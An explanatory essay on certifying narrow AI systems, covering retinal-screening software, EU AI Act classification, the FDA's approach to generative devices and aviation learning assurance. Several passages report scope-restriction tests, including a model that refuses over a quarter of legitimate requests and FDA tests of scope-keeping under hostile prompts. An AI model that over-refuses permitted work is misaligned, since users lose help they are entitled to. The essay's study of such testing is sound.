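# Certifying and monitoring narrow AI systems

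## What certification is and what counts as a narrow system

A narrow AI system does one defined task on a defined range of inputs. Examples include software that checks photographs of the retina for signs of disease and a cockpit program that advises a pilot to turn away from another aircraft. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, does many unrelated tasks. Certification is a formal statement, by a party independent of the maker, that a product meets stated requirements. The practice developed around manufactured goods. When software has learned its behaviour from data, what a certifier can vouch for depends largely on how tightly the maker has specified the software's purpose.

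### A running example: retinal screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause sight loss if it isn't treated in time. A hypothetical model screens for it in ordinary primary-care clinics. Its task is to decide whether an adult with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy should see an eye specialist. Its inputs are two colour photographs of each eye, all taken with the same model of camera, one centred on the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and one on the macula (the area of sharpest vision). Its output is one of three messages: refer the patient; no referral, screen again in twelve months; or photographs too poor to judge. Its users are clinic staff with a few hours' training in eye photography and the clinician who acts on the message.

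The hypothetical model closely resembles a real one, IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in April 2018. The agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, shows how narrowly a maker can define a product's use. The label specifies a single camera, the Topcon NW400, rules out blurred, black-and-white and scanned photographs, and warns against using the software to screen for glaucoma or for diabetes itself. The operators in the trial had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. The trial's pass marks, fixed in advance, were 85% sensitivity (the share of true cases that the system flags) and 82.5% specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag). IDx-DR reached 87.4% and 89.5% respectively.

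Those percentages correspond to 25 missed cases among the 198 patients with the disease and 65 false referrals among the 621 without it. A missed case delays treatment. The FDA judged that risk acceptable partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, so the next screening offers another chance to catch it, though only for patients who come back. A false referral means a visit and some worry for the patient. The FDA saw little danger in this because people with diabetes should have a yearly eye examination anyway, but where specialists are scarce, the visit may displace someone who needs it more.

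The "too poor to judge" message needs as much care as the other two. In the trial, 38 patients never got a usable result, and 10 of them had the disease, about the same proportion as among everyone else. A clinic that treated "no result" as "no disease" would miss cases even if the software never gave a wrong answer. The label therefore includes an instruction to retest such patients or refer them.

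When a task is defined this closely, other makers can also reuse the requirements written for it. The FDA turned its IDx-DR decision into a general device category, "retinal diagnostic software device", with a list of required tests and warnings. The FDA's *TPLC* page for the category shows later clearances for three manufacturers.

### How certification works

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain the common vocabulary. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the umbrella term, conformity assessment, as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". So the process begins with a requirement, for instance that the retinal screener must flag at least 85% of true cases.

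ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to designing certification schemes, lays out a fairly standard order for the steps that follow. The assessor first plans the work and chooses samples, which for the screener means deciding which patients, clinics and operators to include. The assessor then gathers evidence, here by comparing the model's messages with the gradings of expert readers. A reviewer considers whether that evidence is suitable and sufficient, including whether the patients were like those clinics see and whether ordinary staff took the photographs. Someone then decides whether the evidence shows that the product meets the requirement. The draft calls this decision the "defining activity" of the whole process. If the evidence does show this, the certification body issues a certificate.

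A laboratory's verdict covers only the items it tested, but the certificate can cover the entire product, including its use on patients nobody has photographed yet. The certificate's reliability therefore depends on whether the tested sample resembles the later use.

Surveillance means repeating some of the assessment at intervals after certification to check that the certificate still holds. If it does not, the body that issued the certificate can suspend or withdraw it. Surveillance is optional in some schemes. In the simplest type in the draft, the assessor examines samples and certifies the design, with no surveillance afterwards. In the more demanding types, the assessor takes new samples from the factory or from shops, because manufacturing quality can decline. Copies of a program are identical, so an assessor would learn very little about the screener from factory sampling. Surveillance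 of the screener should instead check for new software versions and for changes in the patients and in how clinics take the photographs. The draft allows for this by tying the need for surveillance to how much an object can change over time. It also advises scheme owners to state how far a product may change before it needs a new assessment.

Testing, auditing and certification are separate activities, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The bodies that perform them work to separate standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, matches up these standards for AI.

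| Activity | What the assessor does | Standard for the assessor | In the retinal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measures a characteristic by a set procedure | ISO/IEC 17025 | Runs the model on photographs with known diagnoses and counts the errors |
| Inspection | Examines the object and judges it against requirements, by professional judgement where these are general | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examines an installed system and its warnings in a clinic |
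| Audit | Gathers information and evaluates how far the object meets requirements | ISO/IEC 17021-1, for management systems | Checks whether the maker followed its own release procedure |
| Certification | States, as an independent body, that the object meets the requirements | ISO/IEC 17065 for products, 17021-1 for management systems | Issues a certificate for one software version with one camera |
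| Accreditation | States that an assessment body is competent and impartial | ISO/IEC 17011 | Confirms that the certifier can judge medical imaging software |

Accreditation is a check on the organisations that assess products. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU system, in which private bodies assess the products and a single public accreditation authority in each country assesses and monitors those bodies. Critics object that the private bodies have contracts with the companies they assess.

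Certification comes from a body independent of the maker, while the ISO/IEC vocabulary calls a maker's own statement a declaration. The EU's AI Act relies on self-assessment for some systems and on outside bodies for others. The ISO/IEC vocabulary groups regulators that protect consumers with purchasers and users as "second parties", which have an interest in using the product safely, and it has no word for a second party's approval. Strictly, then, the FDA authorised IDx-DR rather than certifying it, although the steps were the same as in certification (a requirement, evidence, a review and a decision). A certificate carries a legal guarantee only if a law or contract adds one.

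### Certifying the product and certifying its maker

A certificate can also apply to an organisation. Many companies hold one for their quality management system, the documented procedures by which they build, test, change and monitor their products. The ISO/IEC draft treats a management system and a product as different objects with different requirements, even where one scheme covers both. It gives the example of a scheme that certifies a company's environmental management and covers the recycled content of the company's product separately, with its own requirements and statement.

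If the maker of the retinal screener holds a certificate for its quality management, that is some evidence that it documents its training data and investigates complaints. The certificate gives a clinic no figure for missed cases, because a company can follow sound procedures and still produce a model that falls short of 85%. A product certificate supports a claim about one version but gives little reason to trust the next. Some schemes therefore combine the two by testing samples of the product and auditing the maker's procedures, and the draft describes one such combination as well tried. If an assessor can do only one, product certification bears more directly on whether patients get correct results. CEN-CENELEC likewise identify the product standard, ISO/IEC 17065, as the preferred one for outside assessment of high-risk AI systems.

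### Why a general-purpose model resists the same treatment

Testing a product means drawing a sample from its uses, and to draw a sample one needs to know what the uses are. Suppose a system has several uses, where use $u$ makes up a share $w_u$ of all activity and has an error rate $r_u$. The overall error rate is

$$R = \sum_u w_u r_u.$$

The retinal screener has one use, so a trial in representative clinics estimates its error rate directly. Nobody can list all of a chatbot's uses or their shares, and both keep changing after release as people find new things to ask. Even a correct value of $R$ would not help a hospital much, because the hospital needs the error rate on its own task, not an average that includes unrelated tasks such as writing poetry and giving tax advice.

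Language models' breadth comes from their training. Older medical machine learning models learned from data chosen for their task. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) points out that language models learn from diverse, nonspecific and often much larger datasets, and that they converse with both professionals and laypeople.

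Every product has unlisted uses. People open paint tins with screwdrivers, for example, and product law deals with this by holding the maker to an intended purpose. That works tolerably well when the product is plainly bad at everything else. If someone gives the retinal screener a picture of a skin rash, it can only return one of three messages about eyes. A chatbot will discuss the rash fluently, whatever its terms of use say. For a chatbot, then, a stated purpose limits what the maker has promised much more than it limits how people use the product. General-purpose language models carry statements that people should not rely on them for clinical decisions, yet *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the public increasingly uses them for health decisions.

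An assessor can still test a general-purpose model on particular tasks, or certify the management system of the company that trained it, but there is no basis for certifying the model as a whole. The practical alternative is to build something narrower from the model and certify that. Such systems can be "narrow" in quite different senses.

### Three things called narrow

**A purpose-built model**, such as the retinal screener described above, has learned only one task. It can be made from a larger general model or trained from scratch. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) compared ways of making a network that recognises only the even digits in a standard collection of handwritten numerals: training a new network on the even digits, training one to imitate a larger general network, and pruning, which deletes neurons from the general network and then retrains what remains. Pruning gave the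 better trade-off between resources and performance, especially for larger networks, although one of the two pruning methods was very sensitive to its settings. Handwritten digits are a toy problem, but the result suggests that an assessor may not be able to tell how narrow a small model is from its origin, and would want to test whether a pruned model has lost the unwanted abilities.

**A tuned model** is a general-purpose model with extra training on one task. It may do that task very well, but the extra training does not by itself remove its other abilities. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* considers a language model tuned for clinical advice under EU medical device law. That law expects the provider to define, estimate, reduce and monitor the product's risks, but it is hard to estimate the risk of a behaviour that nobody has thought to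 list. The paper argues that the model's remaining general abilities conflict with the law's whole approach.

Developers can also train the model to refuse everything outside its task. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on examples of requests to answer and requests to refuse, then tested them on kinds of irrelevant request that were not in the training. Plain fine-tuning on refusals worked best when the examples were varied, but a method called circuit breakers did better when they had little variety. This method alters the model's internal processing of unwanted requests so that it can no longer answer them normally. In one pair of tests, models trained with circuit breakers refused every irrelevant request of the kinds they had trained on. On unfamiliar kinds, they refused 79% when the permitted work was classification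 and text generation, and 96% when it was mathematics and programming. The results on unfamiliar requests matter most to a certifier, because users will make requests unlike the training examples.

**An instructed model** is a general-purpose model limited only by written instructions or a filter that screens requests. This kind is the cheapest to make and has the weakest claim to being narrow. With instructions alone, the models in the same pair of tests refused only 42% and 28% of the unfamiliar requests. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) found a similar problem in medicine, where two popular language models told to stay within FDA guidelines readily gave the kind of clinical advice that the FDA regulates as a medical device.

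Those models date from 2024, and some later ones do far better on plain off-topic questions. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) used written instructions to turn each of 20 openly available models into 21 single-purpose assistants, and tested them with 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. In English, Qwen-3 (235B) refused 99.3% of these questions and accepted 99% of legitimate requests. Mistral (24B) refused 99.9%, but it also refused more than a quarter of legitimate requests. Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 70% of the off-topic questions, and Llama-3.1 (8B) only 25%.

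The variation between models is more informative than the best score. The same instructions confined one model almost completely and hardly confined another, so a certificate could not rest on the instructions, and replacing the underlying model would invalidate the test results. The 99.3% score was also measured on factual multiple-choice questions, which Lei and colleagues chose because the space of off-topic requests is too large to test in full. General-purpose models present the same sampling problem.

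A general-purpose model can still be part of a narrow system if something firmer than an instruction restricts its inputs and outputs. Suppose the retinal screener ran on a large general model, and ordinary program code passed it only the four photographs and showed the clinic only one of the three messages. Users would then have no access to the model's other abilities, and an assessor could check the code and measure the errors on the one remaining task. Such restrictions are much harder to build around an assistant that takes typed questions and answers in free text, because code cannot reduce its possible answers to a short list.

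## Deciding whether a system can be certified

Before anyone plans a test, an assessor has to judge whether the results could support a certificate. A chatbot that answers in free text may pass every trial its maker runs and still leave the assessor with no figure to put on a certificate, for reasons that were clear from the product description. The assessor can find most such reasons early by asking six questions.

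### Six questions to ask first

The assessor can start by asking whether the maker can describe the system's inputs, and whether the system can detect an input that doesn't fit the description. The assessor needs the description to choose which cases to sample. Detection matters later, because clinics will not always keep to the description and one will eventually buy a different camera. The retinal screener's "too poor to judge" message provides some of this detection, but the screener could still accept a sharp photograph from an unapproved camera.

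Somebody has to write down what counts as correct behaviour before the test, in terms that two assessors would apply in the same way. Otherwise people will argue about what counts as an error after they have seen the results. A grading scale for retinopathy is specific enough, but "give the customer a helpful answer" is too vague. A partial rule is still useful. Even if nobody can define helpfulness, an assessor can check that a shop's AI assistant never promises a refund larger than the shop's policy allows.

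A rule is of little use if nobody can find out the right answer in a particular case. Assessors score outputs against this right answer, called the ground truth, and they need it soon enough to act on it. Suppose clinics screen 1,000 patients a month and it takes a year to learn whether a patient sent home had the disease. By the time the first missed case comes to light, the software will have screened another 12,000 patients. False referrals show up sooner, within weeks, because a specialist examines the referred patients. Nobody examines the patients the software cleared unless the clinic sends a sample of their photographs to expert readers.

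A certificate applies to the version that the assessor tested, so the system has to stay fixed between reviews. A model stored on the clinic's own computer stays fixed, but a product that calls a model over the internet may change when the supplier updates the model, even if the product's maker has changed nothing.

The assessor also needs a record of the training data to check that the model was not trained on the test photographs, which would inflate its score. Comparing the cases in the trial with those in daily use requires logs. Makers who build on another company's model often cannot supply the training records because they never had them.

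Finally, certification depends on whether there is a safe fallback when the system abstains or breaks. If a person can reasonably take over, the system can freely refuse doubtful cases and the maker can narrowly define the inputs it accepts. The fallback has to be available where the product is used, so referral to a specialist doesn't count for a clinic with no specialist within reach.

Adding the answers up into a total would be a mistake. If the inputs, the correct behaviour or the ground truth are missing, a test has nothing to measure, and strong answers to the other questions can't make up for that. But if stability, access or a fallback is missing, the maker can usually supply it through engineering or contracts, by freezing the version, keeping logs or putting a person on call.

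### Four systems compared

The scores below are judgements about typical products of each kind, and a particular maker could do better or worse.

| Question | Collision-avoidance network | Retinal screener | Emotion recognition from faces | Customer-service assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describable, recognisable inputs | Yes: a few numbers with known ranges | Mostly: one camera, set views, a quality check | Partly: software can find a face but not the situation around it | No: customers can type anything |
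| Written rule for correct behaviour | Yes: avoid collisions without needless turns | Yes: a grading scale | No: no agreed rule leads from face to feeling | Partly: policy facts, but not helpfulness |
| Timely ground truth | Yes: simulated encounters | Partly: expert readers can supply it, at a cost | No | Partly: staff can check facts and refunds |
| Fixed between reviews | Yes | Yes, if the maker locks it | Yes, if the maker locks it | Only if the supplier holds the version |
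| Access to data and logs | Yes | Yes, by agreement with clinics | Partly: the logs are sensitive images | Partly: the supplier keeps the training data |
| Safe fallback | Partly: a pilot has only seconds | Yes, where specialists are available | Yes: ask the person | Yes: a human agent |

The collision-avoidance network comes closest to an ideal case. Engineers designed the best-known example, ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft. They computed a very large table of the best advice for each situation, then trained small neural networks to imitate the table using far less memory. The inputs are numbers such as the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and the speeds of both aircraft, and the output is one of five pieces of advice. An assessor can therefore check separately whether a network agrees with the table and whether the table's advice prevents collisions in simulation. The inputs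 are few enough that researchers have proved some properties of the networks for whole ranges of input. These checks and proofs do not protect against a faulty sensor that reports a plausible but wrong distance.

Emotion recognition does tolerably well on the engineering questions but fails on the two that matter most. Developers usually get their labels by asking people what emotion a photographed face shows. A model that agrees with 95% of those labels has learned to predict what onlookers would say, which is not necessarily what the person felt. Psychologists dispute how reliably faces reveal feelings, since people also scowl when they concentrate and smile when they are embarrassed. An assessor could honestly certify that the software predicts onlookers' labels, but few buyers want that. The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety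 reasons, and treats most other uses as high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues explain that makers of high-risk biometric systems can assess themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards.

The customer-service assistant fails the criterion for inputs, but it has the best fallback of the four systems. An assessor could decline to certify the conversation and instead certify a narrower claim, such as that ordinary code checks every refund against the shop's policy before the shop pays it.

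### Narrow use and narrow ability

The shop's assistant has a narrow use, answering questions about orders, but its model can probably also write software and discuss symptoms. Narrow use depends on what the maker offers and what the surrounding product permits, while narrow ability is a property of the model itself. A shop deciding whether to buy the assistant mainly needs to know about its use. Ability matters more to anyone worried about theft or deliberate misuse, because a thief who copies the model can ignore the terms of service.

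EU law mostly classifies systems by their use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) start from the purpose that the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If those materials present a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. This is a sensible defence against such contradictions, but it only requires the provider to present the system consistently, so a provider could satisfy it without changing the model.

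Some campaigners and researchers want licences to depend on ability as well. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a group that campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), proposes three licences for the United States. One covers training runs above 10^25 computing operations and another covers large data centres. The third, an application licence, would require anyone building on a licensed model to declare the purposes and sectors of use. ControlAI wants it partly to stop companies from developing a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for only one narrow use. A declaration alone cannot prevent that, so the regulator would also need to test the model in the sectors that the applicant left out. ControlAI also proposes automatic approval for applications similar to earlier ones, which would require the regulator to compare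 the abilities of the different versions.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan that aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, includes the condition that AI systems should not improve other AI systems. The plan limits this condition to "found systems", which developers find by mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. A reader objected that this category covers nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT. It also covers the retinal screener, so the method of construction does not separate narrow systems from general ones. The screener's maker could still easily show that it meets the condition, because its three possible messages about eyes are no help in building a model. The maker of a model that writes code would have to show that the model lacks the ability to improve other AI systems.

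Avin's flowchart in *AI Regulation* makes specialisation a separate stage for the very few developers who train new large models. They would first train a model for broad competence, under outside evaluation, and then choose the domains where it could be useful. Before training the model to specialise, they would submit the training plan to an external audit and log it with the regulator. If specialisation produced perverse or unexpected behaviour, they would stop and report it. The useful evidence would be results from the same tests run before and after specialisation. The model starts with broad abilities by design, so if anyone intends to rely on those abilities being gone, the developer should have to show that they are.

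*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, puts the burden of proof on developers. Aguirre sees the most acute risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) in systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality. Developers of such systems would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even without proof of fault. A developer could return to the ordinary fault-based rule by making a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that the system is small, weak, narrow, passive or adequately controlled. A self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, would stay under its existing regulation. A developer can show fairly easily that a system is small by counting the computing operations used to train it, but there is no comparable measure of narrowness.

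The obvious evidence for a missing ability is a test in which the model fails to show it. How much that is worth depends on how good the test is. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a model has an unwanted ability or lacks it, and suppose the test would reveal the ability, if present, with probability $d$. After a test that reveals nothing, the probability that the model has the ability anyway is

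$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{1-d}{2-d}.$$

If an assessor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a system has the ability, and a test that catches it nine times in ten doesn't find it, the chance falls to about 9%. If $d$ is 0.3, it falls only to 41%. Ten independent tests with $d = 0.3$ would bring it down to about 3%, but tests of a model are rarely independent. If an ability appears only after a little extra training, or only with the right software tools attached, ten rounds of typed questions will all miss it for the same reason. The assessor also usually doesn't know $d$. If even one test elicits the ability, though, the assessor knows the system has it.

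Refusals are even weaker evidence, because a model that declines a request may still be able to fulfil it. Mathematical bounds on how often a language model strays from its topic apply to its answers under stated conditions, but do not establish what else it could do with more training.

An assessor can get better evidence of whether a model has lost an ability by trying to bring it back. The assessor could give a skilled team a fixed budget to retrain the model for the unwanted task, and give another team the same budget to train a comparable model that never had the ability. If the first team succeeds much sooner, the training meant to remove the ability probably only suppressed it. This costs more than asking the model questions, and the assessor has to test each ability separately, so a regulator would need a short list of the abilities that matter.

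### Narrow systems that carry large risks

ControlAI expects specialised AI to strengthen the economy but considers superintelligence a threat. Aguirre's safe harbour for narrow systems is based on a similar expectation. This expectation is often right, since a system with one task has fewer ways to go wrong, but the size of the possible harm depends on the task.

Biological design models are the clearest counterexample. They learn from protein or genetic sequences and propose new ones, which can help researchers develop medicines. Policymakers worry that the same ability might help someone create something harmful. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but set the threshold at 10^23, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order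 in January 2025.

A biological model trained with 10^24 operations would fall below ControlAI's threshold for a training licence and Aguirre's threshold for reporting. ControlAI would also ban certain capabilities in models of any size, namely surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping from a designated environment, improving other AI systems, and being "unbounded" without a safety case. A biological model could be dangerous without any of these. Under Aguirre's scheme, its developer could claim the safe harbour for narrow systems and would then be liable only if at fault. Avin's flowchart fits this case better in one respect, because it bases the level of control on the risks expected from the model's capabilities rather than on its breadth. However, the flowchart applies only to large models.

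Certification as described so far would not help much either, because it establishes that outputs are correct, and here the danger comes from correct outputs. A certificate of accuracy might even attract people who want to misuse the model. The relevant controls limit who may use the model and who can turn a design into physical material, for example through customer checks by companies that synthesise DNA. An assessor should therefore add a seventh question to the six, asking what someone could do with a correct output.

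### The EU exemption for narrow procedural tasks

The AI Act uses "narrow" in another sense, to describe how little a system contributes to a decision. A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment. Or it may serve one of the sensitive uses listed in an annex, such as recruitment or education. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the second group if they pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing a decision.

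Cuatrecasas, a law firm, lists four conditions, and a system must meet one of them to avoid being classed as high-risk. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. Examples in the Act's recitals include software that sorts incoming documents into categories and software that polishes the language of a finished text. A system that profiles people is high-risk even if it meets one of the conditions.

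The retinal screener shows how much this meaning differs from the everyday one. It has one task and three possible outputs, but as a medical device that needs outside assessment, it enters the high-risk class as a regulated product, so the exemption does not apply. A tool that ranks job applicants also has a single task, but its ranking influences who gets an interview. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) adds that a recruitment system can be high-risk even if it only supports a human recruiter, although human involvement may help show that an exemption applies.

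Critics mainly object that the exemption lets a company judge whether its own product is high-risk. More than a hundred civil-society organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, asked legislators to remove it for this reason during the 2023 negotiations. The company has an interest in deciding that its product is not high-risk, because the product then needs no conformity assessment. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and national authorities can overrule it, but only if they examine the case. Descriptions such as "preparatory task" are also open to interpretation. For example, software that summarises job applications prepares for a recruiter's assessment but also determines what the recruiter reads.

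The Commission's draft guidelines address part of this by calling for a narrow reading of the four conditions. According to Cuatrecasas, they also deny the exemption to a component of a larger AI system if the system's combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. That would stop a provider from gaining the exemption by dividing a hiring system into several harmless-looking parts. However, the guidelines are not binding, and they leave the initial judgement with the provider. There is also no record of enforcement, because the 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027.

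### The FDA's approach to generative devices

Generative medical devices produce text or other content instead of choosing from a fixed list, so they do badly on the questions about inputs and correct behaviour. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to handle these devices, in a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy. As quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the agency doubts that evaluation methods developed for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" will suit these devices, and considers it unreasonable to test every conceivable input.

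The FDA would first place each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, from offering information, to directing the user, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the output is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rank. The FDA would also consider how a conversation could realistically develop, because a chat that begins with general information can end by directing treatment.

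The grid is a better guide to risk than narrowness, since a single-purpose device can fall anywhere on it. Makers cannot yet tell from the grid what they need to do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that the FDA has not specified how much evidence each region of the grid requires or how the regions correspond to existing device risk classes.

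The FDA's approach to evidence borrows from how medicine qualifies doctors. A device would take the equivalent of an examination, with up to ten elements depending on its use. One element tests whether the device keeps to its scope under hostile prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations, and refusing too much also counts as failure. Another repeats and rewords questions to check that the answers stay consistent. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The options range from past patient data, through "shadow" use in which the device runs in a clinic without affecting care, to a prospective clinical study. The FDA would examine the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it, not just the underlying model, so its concern is narrow use.

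The comparison with doctors is imperfect because language models' errors are less regular than people's. An examination can sample a small part of medicine because a person's skills tend to be correlated, so a doctor who can answer the hard questions can almost always answer the easy ones. A language model's high score on sampled questions is weaker evidence of how it would do on the rest. Testing varied wordings and whole conversations reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

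Where no single correct answer exists, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. But pass marks should follow from a written statement of what the device must do, and Lenz notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA does not discuss how makers of generative devices should write one. Lenz says this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or assessment. A panel of clinicians can only partly replace such a statement, since its members may disagree about what the device was supposed to do.

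The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, strongly favours this and argues that monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could predict. Lenz points out that the FDA has offered something similar before but has been reluctant to adopt it in practice. That reluctance is reasonable, because monitoring can replace earlier evidence only if somebody learns the correct answers quickly. With open-ended medical advice, people often learn them late or never, so the devices that are hardest to test before approval may also be the hardest to monitor.

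According to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a professional society for regulatory staff, the paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, and formal policy could be years away. The FDA has already cleared at least one device built around a language model. UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, works under a clinician's supervision, and Innolitics describes it as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. An assessor can fully specify the protocol's correct behaviour, but still needs to test whether the conversational layer passes the patient's information to the protocol accurately and reports the result without altering it.

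## Defining the operating domain and the pass mark

If a system looks certifiable, the next step is to specify exactly what a test must show. The maker starts from an intended purpose, which for the retinal screener might be "detecting diabetic retinopathy in primary care". That phrase is too vague to plan a trial from, because it leaves open which patients count, who takes the photographs, what happens to a blurred one and how many missed cases are too many. The maker settles the first three questions by defining an operating domain, the range of inputs and conditions in which the maker's claims apply, and the last by setting a pass mark, the performance level the system has to reach.

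### From a purpose to an operating domain

Aviation has the most developed method. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described it in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), a concept paper on what the agency expects to require of applicants. An applicant first lists the people who will use the system, with their responsibilities, training and skills. The applicant then describes how these people will use the system in a series of scenarios, including some in which it is working badly. The applicant uses the scenarios to derive the "operational domain", the conditions in which the whole system should work, such as weather and geography.

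The learned component then gets its own, more detailed domain, called the "operational design domain". For a system that guides a landing by camera, this might add brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. These can affect whether the model recognises a runway, though pilots would be unlikely to list them as operating conditions.

Ranges in a domain often depend on each other. Eye photography without pupil-widening drops needs a dim room, because the pupil narrows in bright light. If the screener's maker listed "with or without drops" and "any indoor lighting" as separate ranges, the domain would include undilated eyes in bright rooms, where many photographs would come out too dark. EASA therefore asks applicants to define dependent ranges together.

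The domain also has to cover the human's role. EASA classifies systems by who decides and who acts. At Level 1 the system supports a person, who makes the decision. At Level 2 it can choose and carry out actions while a person watches and can override it, and at Level 3 the person has little or no role. The retinal screener would be at Level 1, because a clinician acts on its message. If the clinic's computer booked the specialist appointment automatically unless someone cancelled it, the system would be at Level 2, and a trial would have to check whether clinicians notice wrong bookings. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warned that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking applicants whether the role expected of that person is realistic when things go wrong.

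Finally, the applicant has to specify how the system will detect inputs outside the domain. The screener's software can read the camera model from the image file and reject an unapproved one, but it cannot determine from a photograph whether the patient already has a specialist, so staff have to check. The specification should name who or what enforces each limit in the domain, because stating a limit does not by itself prevent use outside it.

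This work is fairly new. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) presented their paper, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, as a first rigorous account of such domains. Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives. Werner offers a procedure for deriving the component's domain from the scenarios and a breakdown of the system's functions.

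### Why tracing requirements to code breaks down

Ordinary avionics software comes with evidence linking each requirement to the code that implements it. Suppose a warning must sound when an aircraft descends below a certain height with its landing gear up. A reviewer can find the lines that compare the height with the limit, run tests that exercise them, and confirm that every line serves a requirement. The last check matters because code that serves no requirement may do something nobody wanted.

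A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, often millions of numbers that training adjusts together. People cannot interpret the weights, so they cannot readily link them to particular requirements, as engineers from two helicopter makers and an avionics company explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer). A reviewer can still trace the code that multiplies inputs by weights, but that code would be the same for a good network and a bad one.

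Measuring test coverage also stops working for neural networks. Testers of ordinary software record which parts of the code their tests run, and any part that never runs is a gap in the testing. But every neuron in a network takes some part in every calculation, so a single test case can produce 100% coverage.

### Learning assurance

EASA's replacement is "learning assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting errors in how a model learns from data. It aims to provide enough confidence that the component meets its requirements, keeps working despite disturbances and performs well on new data. EASA draws the process as a W. The outer strokes represent the usual engineering sequence of requirements followed by tests, and the middle represents a second sequence for data and training. For the retinal screener, the process would run roughly as follows.

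1. **Requirements.** The maker defines the domain and sets requirements for the data, such as where photographs may come from and how accurate their labels must be. Specialists review the ranges.
2. **Data.** The maker collects, labels and cleans the photographs, then divides them into three independent sets. It uses the training set to fit the model, the validation set to compare versions during development, and the test set for verification.
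3. **Training.** The maker chooses performance measures, trains the model and records the data and settings behind each version.
4. **Verification of the trained model.** The maker runs it on the test set and on noisy or unusual photographs, and estimates how much worse it might do on new patients.
5. **Implementation.** The maker converts the model to run on a clinic's computer and tests it again, because conversion can change its outputs.
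6. **Verification of the whole system.** The maker tests the camera, software and staff together against the original requirements.

The maker can return to an earlier step if the results are poor. But each time it changes the model in response to the test set, the set becomes a less independent check.

This process replaces tracing from requirement to code with tracing from requirement to data to model version. The new chain is weaker in one respect, because a reviewer can account for everything in an ordinary program, whereas learning assurance shows that the network works on a sample and that competent people prepared the sample. EASA therefore limits what it will accept. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. For models trained on labelled data, EASA will at first exclude levels A and B. It also requires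 the model to stay frozen after approval.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual products instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose it as a trial because it is only advisory and is rated level D. The company submitted the network's design, domain, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance. A regulator can therefore reach such an agreement without a general standard, at least where a wrong answer does little harm.

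### The rules and the standard are still drafts

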